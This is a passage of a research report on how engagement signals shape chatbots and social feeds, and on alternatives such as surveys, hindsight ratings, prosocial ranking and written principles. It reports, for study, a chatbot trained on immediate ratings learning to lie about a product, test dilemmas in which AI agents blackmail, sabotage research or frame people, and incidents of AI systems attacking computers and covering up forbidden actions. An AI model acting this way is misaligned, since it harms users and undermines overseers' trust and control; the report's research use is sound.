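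Developers can measure replies and return visits quickly, but regret or progress towards a goal may take weeks to appear and have many causes. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem, because it is hard to tell which answers led to a later result. Training therefore tends to rely on signals available after every answer, even when users care more about what happens later.

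### Wanting to return without enjoying it more

People sometimes want to repeat an experience even as they enjoy it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this can happen with chatbots that try to form relationships. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to extremely warm. The warmer versions expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and gradually disclosed more about themselves. The researchers made the model warmer or colder by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity or subtracting it.

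Participants talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional subjects or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with those that avoided forming a relationship. Scores given in points use a scale from 0 to 100.

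| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

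After the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the advantage had fallen to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same period, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A developer who collected ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated how engaging people would find these versions a month later.

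Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was fairly close to that level. Making a chatbot slightly more relationship-seeking could therefore raise its ratings and make users more attached to it without improving their health.

The researchers also grouped participants by how each person's answers changed. About 45% came to like the chatbot more and feel sadder when conversations ended, while 23% felt sadder although they liked it less. Kirk and colleagues treat the second pattern as an early sign of dependency. Random changes in people's answers would put some participants in each group, so the 23% is not an estimate of how many people became dependent. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people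 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When relationship-seeking was combined with emotional conversations, about one more person showed it for every 11.

The evidence on behaviour was weaker. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, but relationship-seeking did not significantly change this share overall. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access. The study also scheduled the conversations, so it could measure whether people said they wanted more AI companionship but not whether they would have come back on their own.

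The relationship-seeking versions did not measurably harm health on average either. They improved people's mood slightly during a conversation, though less as the month went on. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics all month were better off, and those who discussed their emotions were about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful, but they had not randomly assigned people to the month-long or single-conversation study.

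### Prolonged use and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time using it ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to use it, while the researchers randomly assigned voice or text and the type of conversation. The team's preregistered questions, set out in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about the effects of those assigned conditions. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one made people lonelier.

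Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. They linked increases in chatbot use to loneliness, but also found that people who became lonelier were more inclined to seek companionship from AI. A company that saw these people return more often could wrongly conclude that they were more satisfied with the chatbot.

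*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study of companion chatbots covered in this report, has the same difficulty. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at first tended to keep using it, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Less in-person contact accounted for much of this association. But the second survey measured chatbot use, contact with other people and well-being at the same time, so people who were already withdrawing may have turned to the app more. The second survey also lacked nearly two-thirds of the original participants.

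#### Trials of chatbots meant to help

Random assignment deals with this problem, though the results depend on the chatbot and on what people would otherwise do. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot, text another new student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports an improvement of about 9%. Fisher notes in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* that conversations with the chatbot generally felt good at the time. Ratings collected after each conversation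 might therefore have missed the lack of lasting benefit.

Other experiments have been more favourable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness temporarily, including over a week, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. It also notes that the students in the texting trial had met their human partners briefly beforehand, which may have given those partners an advantage. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, loneliness fell faster over a semester among students with an AI well-being tool than among those without it. The effect was tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations, and the tool had no detectable effect on negative emotions.

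#### Giving up AI for two weeks

Prolonged use may affect people's social lives even when they do not use a chatbot for company. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mostly for productivity. The researchers paid participants to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants.

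The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing more people in person. The break did not significantly affect time spent working, emotional state or broader psychological well-being. About 8% of written comments described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help that the person would otherwise have sought from AI.

The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer, but it did not depend on how much time they usually spent using ChatGPT each day. Daily minutes may therefore be a poor measure of how much a chatbot has replaced contact with other people. When a user returns to ask ChatGPT a question, the visit counts as engagement even if the user would otherwise have asked a colleague and enjoyed the conversation.

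Participants knew which group they were in and had agreed to give up AI for money, so their answers may partly reflect their expectations. Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. The 14-day group also reported using AI less, although usage records some participants shared showed no significant difference.

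## Replacing or correcting engagement signals

The simplest correction is to stop using a misleading signal. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher on the basis of predictions that someone would comment on them or share them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports this change and the results of a workshop where 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms, compared what their companies had tried. After removing a signal, developers need something to replace it. They can ask people what they want, wait to see the outcomes, rank for an aim they have chosen themselves, or train a model on written principles.

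### Asking users

Platforms often ask users about single posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" They show each question to a small random sample of users. The sample includes people who never like or reply to anything, which is an advantage over engagement signals, since those come mostly from a small share of very active people. But the less active people may still not answer, and few users answer often enough for a platform to rank their feeds from their answers alone.

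Many platforms, like YouTube, therefore train models to predict the missing answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used item surveys, and one reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers. This is a weak correlation. If both followed bell curves, the model would pick the post a user rated higher in only about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy also varied by subject, so a model that worked for cat videos could do worse on politics. These models rely partly on engagement, so they still have some of its biases.

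Weak predictions can still matter when a platform applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with users staying on the platform long term, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

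#### What people say about themselves

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants often found that people answered very differently when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. Researchers have long used indirect questions about other people because people describe themselves more flatteringly than others. For example, someone who enjoys angry arguments may deny it but accurately report that other people enjoy them.

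People also tend to rate generously. On five-point scales, platforms struggled to get any answers except 4 and 5, which do little to show which of two posts is better. YouTube responded by making most of the options superlative. Its scale was "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding".

A company can try several survey questions until one gives the answer it wants. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a platform can look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Users may have agreed with the resulting changes, but they did not know what their answers would be used to decide.

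Even honest answers reflect only what bothers the respondent. Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' stated preferences, and it removed insults to the reader's own side but kept most of the insults to the other side.

#### Questions about the whole experience

Some surveys ask people how satisfied they are with the platform or with their lives. These questions come closer to what matters, but changes in ranking rarely shift the answers enough to detect. In experiments lasting one to six months, ranking changes have typically moved broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A company would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each to detect one of 0.01.

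Narrower survey questions work better. Meta asked users whether they had experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past week, and ranking changes did affect the answers. These surveys can also detect harm that a classifier misses, since whether a message is harassment may depend on who sent it.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check engagement signals rather than replace them. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less. If the two rise together, it can keep using its behavioural data, which is much more plentiful than survey data. This check needs far fewer answers than using surveys to rank every post, but it has all the same problems with question wording.

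Chatbot developers also ask broad questions. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a project in which nearly 81,000 Claude users explained how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared, and says the company uses its research to change Claude's behaviour. Such answers can influence a developer's general aims, but a reward model cannot learn from them which of two replies is better, and they leave out people who do not use Claude.

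### Letting users steer

A user can also change a feed directly by muting a word, blocking an account or pressing "see less". Most platforms at the workshop reported that only a few percent of users used any control other than following accounts. One platform increased participation up to tenfold by prompting people or making the controls easier to find.

People may leave a setting unchanged even if they are not content with the default. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Both figures mostly reflect who bothered to open the settings, so neither reliably measures how many people want to see like counts.

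Few people use negative controls, but those who do provide useful information. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, but it trained a model on signals such as the small X that hides a post, and used the model in ranking. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

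Controls are easy to abuse when they affect what other people see. Groups of users report or hide posts they want to suppress, and platforms respond by limiting how much these signals count or by scoring how trustworthy each user is. Users have no reason to abuse a control in this way if it changes only their own feed.

#### Telling the system in words

Typed requests, like those Facebook now accepts, could make controls more expressive. Lazar and colleagues propose going further, with recommenders built on language models that keep a plain-language description of the user's preferences, which the user could read and correct. Because such a system can judge a post by reading it, it would not need to record everyone's clicks, and an independent company could run one. Earlier attempts to let outsiders rank a platform's posts have largely stalled because the platforms don't share their behavioural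 data, though Bluesky's custom feeds are a partial exception.

Ashton and Franklin suggest something similar on a smaller scale. A recommender that infers someone likes musicals from the 1970s could show them this inference and ask whether it is right. Their answer could distinguish cases that look the same in a viewing log. A user who watched three of the musicals with a visiting aunt could reject the inference, and one who watches them as a guilty pleasure could say so.

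Written feedback depends on people being willing and able to explain themselves. Workshop participants doubted that users who ignore a feedback button would write full sentences. Interviews in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people correct chatbots, somewhat support this doubt. Several interviewees preferred trying a new prompt to explaining what had gone wrong, and some said they knew what they wanted but could not phrase it.

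### Waiting to see whether people come back

Return visits are also a behavioural signal, but they take longer to collect than clicks and take more effort from the user. A misleading headline can get a click from someone who will not trust the site again.

Two experiments show that a change's effect on engagement can reverse over time. YouTube tried moving trashy and tabloid-style videos lower in its ranking. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Facebook did the reverse, giving a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality controls, such as those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, which would have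 been too early to see the reversal in either experiment.

Return visits sometimes favor engagement-based ranking, though. Platforms that have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years report that those users spend much less time on the platform and are less likely to stay. Users in Twitter's chronological group, which began in 2016, saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. A company that treated return visits as proof of value would conclude that engagement-based ranking serves people better than no ranking.

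That conclusion depends on why people come back. Habit accounts for part of the phone use that Allcott and colleagues measured, and many students in the TikTok study stayed because their friends did. Lonely people may return to a chatbot more often without being better off. Waiting longer filters out content that people regret within weeks, but it doesn't help when people cannot easily leave the product. Optimising over a longer period also increases the reward a system can get from changing its users' tastes, as in the simulations by Carroll and colleagues.

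Return visits are also hard to use in practice, because a platform cannot tell which of the two hundred posts a person saw yesterday brought them back. To find the weights that keep people longest, it would have to run many large, slow experiments, but it has the capacity to test only a few combinations. Ordinary logs are more plentiful, but they mix the effect of the posts with differences between the people who saw them.

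Platforms therefore look for immediate actions that predict whether a user will return later. Workshop participants thought the best predictors were actions that require effort or intention, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post. X's public code gives bookmarks a weight of zero, so either X has found otherwise or it is not ranking posts to bring users back.

### Rating a chatbot after the consequences are known

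People usually rate a chatbot's advice before acting on it, so the rating depends on how well they expect the advice to work, which the chatbot can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when the judge learns the outcome before rating the advice.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. An honest chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, and the value to the customer is 0. A dishonest one claims that a certain model has 8K. If a suitable television would be worth 1, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and the customer is 90% sure of the claim, the purchase looks worth

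0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

at the end of the chat. Training on ratings given at that moment favours the lie, by 0.8 to 0. Once the box is open the purchase is worth −1, and training on ratings given then favours honesty.

Waiting for real customers to open real boxes would be slow, and in some settings it would expose them to harm. Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome instead, in four steps:

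1. The chatbot advises a customer played by a language model. It can see the price and features of three products, but the customer can't.
2. The customer picks a product or decides to buy nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, for instance whether the product turns out to meet the customer's requirement.
4. The simulated customer compares two such episodes, including their outcomes, and chooses the better one. Training then proceeds as usual.

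The simulator is not given what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot make the outcome look better by exaggerating, and training gives it no incentive to exaggerate. The simulator may still be wrong about the outcome.

The researchers measured the true value of each purchase separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. They trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task. When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average true value fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. When training used simulated outcomes, both rose.

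The pattern also appeared in restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. Models trained with hindsight on the shopping task did better than conventionally trained ones on public truthfulness tests unrelated to shopping. In an online study, the hindsight method improved human participants' outcomes and satisfaction.

A shop is an easy case, because product data shows whether a television has 8K resolution. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, the simulator would have to predict how two lives will go. The chatbot still could not make the simulated outcome sound better than it was, but a simulator that wrongly predicted happy endings for most breakups would train the chatbot to recommend them. People may also disagree about how good an outcome is, whereas everyone in the experiment agreed that a customer who wanted 8K should get it.

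#### Asking again later

For personal advice, developers would probably have to follow up with real people. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode optimised for long-term well-being, using signals such as less regret or progress towards the user's goals. Psychologists have validated questionnaires for some of these outcomes, but few people would answer one months after a conversation.

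To avoid paternalism, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them as a coach would. Users could always overrule it. This answers the objection of paternalism for people who want to be challenged, but it does less for people who mistake flattery for impartial advice, since they have no reason to choose the coach. The company may also lose income, because some users would be better off talking to the chatbot less.

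### Ranking for a chosen social aim

Surveys and return visits are both ways to estimate what is good for the user. A platform can also rank for something that no single user's behaviour reveals, such as less hostility between political parties. The Bluesky experiment used a feed of this kind, and a larger test followed.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the normal ranking of feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers recruited 9,386 American adults, who installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds, and randomly assigned each participant to the normal ranking or one of the alternatives. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election. All five alternatives used automated classifiers to identify posts, and three had won a competition judged by experts. The table gives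 each alternative's effect on affective polarization, in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on groups | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
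| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats should find valuable | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on the user's interests from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

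Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. Diverse Approval was the only ranking that reduced the time people spent on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Those two rankings may have replaced posts people valued or shown them news they found upsetting.

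#### How the researchers read the result

Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms could reduce polarization somewhat without necessarily losing engagement. Because engagement rose on X, they suggest that a platform's current ranking is not always the best available, even for its own business. But use fell on the other two platforms, as Stafford points out in a newsletter commentary, *Another algorithm is possible*. He speculates that X had become so infuriating that people found the alternative rankings a relief, but neither he nor the researchers can explain why X differed.

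The researchers also expect such a ranking to have a larger effect if a platform adopted it than it had in their experiment. They could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. If everyone's ranking rewarded constructive posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them, and less polarized users might share less polarizing material. Researchers can't test this by changing the feeds of scattered individuals. People who write posts might equally learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, as publishers learned to write headlines for clicks.

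#### Whether the effect is too small to matter

A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would move the average person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The study therefore provides little evidence that reducing polarization in this way would also reduce political violence.

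The result may also be partly luck. The experiment had ten main outcomes, and polarization passed the usual 5% threshold but not the 1% threshold. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, at least one would still pass the 5% threshold about 40% of the time. However, the researchers had committed in advance to combining the five rankings, so they couldn't pick the most flattering comparison afterwards, and the effect is similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. Chance is therefore not the most likely explanation, but the true effect could be close to zero.

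In reply, Stray and colleagues say that 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of the rise in American affective polarization. As with the similar comparison by Piccardi and colleagues, this partly reflects how slow that rise is. A better argument is that a ranking can run indefinitely for everyone at once. Other methods of reducing polarization, such as a single conversation or video, achieve 5.4 points on average, but their effects tend to fade and they have to reach each person separately. Six months is long enough for most users to have adjusted to the change in ranking, so its effect does not seem to depend on novelty.

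People could object to the aim as well as the size. Someone who thinks the other party threatens democracy may not want a feed that makes its supporters seem nicer, and may want even less to feel cooler towards their own side. The researchers say they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it, but they and their judges chose the aim without a vote by the participants.

### Written principles that outrank ratings

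Chatbot developers can write down how a model should behave and train it accordingly. Claude's constitution, a document of about 20,000 words, describes the model's intended values and character. Anthropic uses it in both supervised training, where the model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*.

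Written principles outrank user ratings only if the developer designs training and release decisions that way. If the principles are one reward signal among several, enough thumbs-up ratings can outweigh them. A developer could instead discard every answer that breaks a principle and use ratings only to choose among the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI had written principles, and testers who knew them thought the new version of GPT-4o felt wrong, but the company followed the users' ratings and released it.

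One argument for principles is consistency. A model that applies the same standard to every user would not encourage a reckless plan just because one user will reward it. Outsiders can also read a published principle and object to it. No one had written down that Meta's chatbot should say goodbye too often, so outsiders could not object until someone noticed the behavior. Principles can also cover situations that no user has rated.

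A drawback of setting a chatbot's values in a written document is that a few people at one company decide how it should treat millions of others, most of whom will never read the document. A mistaken principle affects every conversation at once. Ratings at least let users object, even if only a minority give them. Publishing the document lets people criticize it, but the company does not have to act on the criticism.

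Principles also need interpreting. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for social harmony, the criteria rewarded it for not correcting users' factual errors. A developer can prevent this by stating that honesty comes before harmony, but only after noticing the conflict.

#### How far training on principles carries over

A model may learn to recite its principles without following them, or follow them only in situations like those in its training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, mainly with older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.

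| Training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of the following | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the AI explaining its values | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of the explained examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The last row is the most informative because the model never faced a dilemma itself in that training. It only advised people, and another step rewrote the answers to fit the constitution. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the row above, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19%. Teaching the reasons for an action therefore seems to have carried over better than showing the action alone.

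Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one test, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models first trained on documents about different written principles could learn different values from identical later training.

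None of these tests checked whether training on principles holds up when users reward the opposite behaviour. The reinforcement learning in the study by Kutasov and colleagues was meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the constitution. They say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting a reward that encourages bad behaviour. If thumbs ratings reward flattery, a model trained on a constitution that explains honesty well may still learn to flatter.

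Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues chose the methods that generalized best and had also found that training on close copies of a test did not improve separate audits. But given Lindsey's account, it is unsafe to assume that a principle holds in contexts where nobody has checked.

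### Choices from deliberately diverse raters

A company can recruit raters from groups that disagree and train on their choices, which is a middle option between counting users' clicks and letting a developer decide. Community Alignment is a dataset built this way. Its raters favoured agreeable answers much less than those in the other two datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, though the mix of raters may not be the reason.

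Recruiting diverse raters changes little if the developer averages their choices. Suppose 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another. In the first group 70% approve of answer A, but in the second only 10% do, while 55% of each group approve of answer B. Averaged across all raters, A wins by 58% to 55%. A rule that ranks answers by their approval in the group that likes them least chooses B, by 55% to 10%.

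Feeds provide some evidence for rules of this second kind, often called bridging. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with one side. Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, favours notes that people who usually disagree find helpful. Twitter's researchers found that such notes scored higher for helpfulness and for correcting false information.

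Bridging does not correct for a weakness that all the groups share. If people in every country like being told they were right in a quarrel, diverse raters will reward that as reliably as any others. Bridging can also favour bland answers over true ones that one group resents. Someone has to decide which divisions count, and a panel balanced between Republicans and Democrats may include hardly anyone who is under 25 or does not speak English. Paid raters also judge other people's conversations, which may protect them from flattery but means they know less about what the user needed.

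### How the four compare

| | Coverage | Cost | Ease of gaming | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking users | A small sample answers; models guess the rest, weakly | Low per question, but large samples for broad outcomes | Hard with random surveys, easier with reports and blocks | Users, within questions the company writes |
| Waiting | Return visits cover all users; later outcomes cover few | Months of experiments or follow-up, less if simulated | Hard for authors, but habit and attachment also raise return visits | Users, once the company has chosen the outcome and the delay |
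| Ranking for a social aim | Every post that a classifier can assess | A classifier has to read each post | Authors can write for the classifier | Whoever chooses the aim |
| Written principles | Every answer, including situations nobody has rated | Mostly writing, training and checking | Users cannot vote them down, but a model can satisfy the wording alone | The developer |

The methods with the widest coverage give users the least say. A classifier or a written principle can apply to every post or conversation because it doesn't require users' opinions. Surveys and follow-up questions do, so a model has to guess the answers for most posts and conversations.

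Alternatives to engagement signals can also check one another. A random survey could show whether people find their feeds worse when the ranking pursues a social aim, as participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly did. Hindsight ratings could test whether a principle that sounds wise leads to advice that people are later glad they took. Both checks need far fewer answers than ranking or training does. A few thousand replies can be enough to reveal a problem, though too few to correct it post by post.
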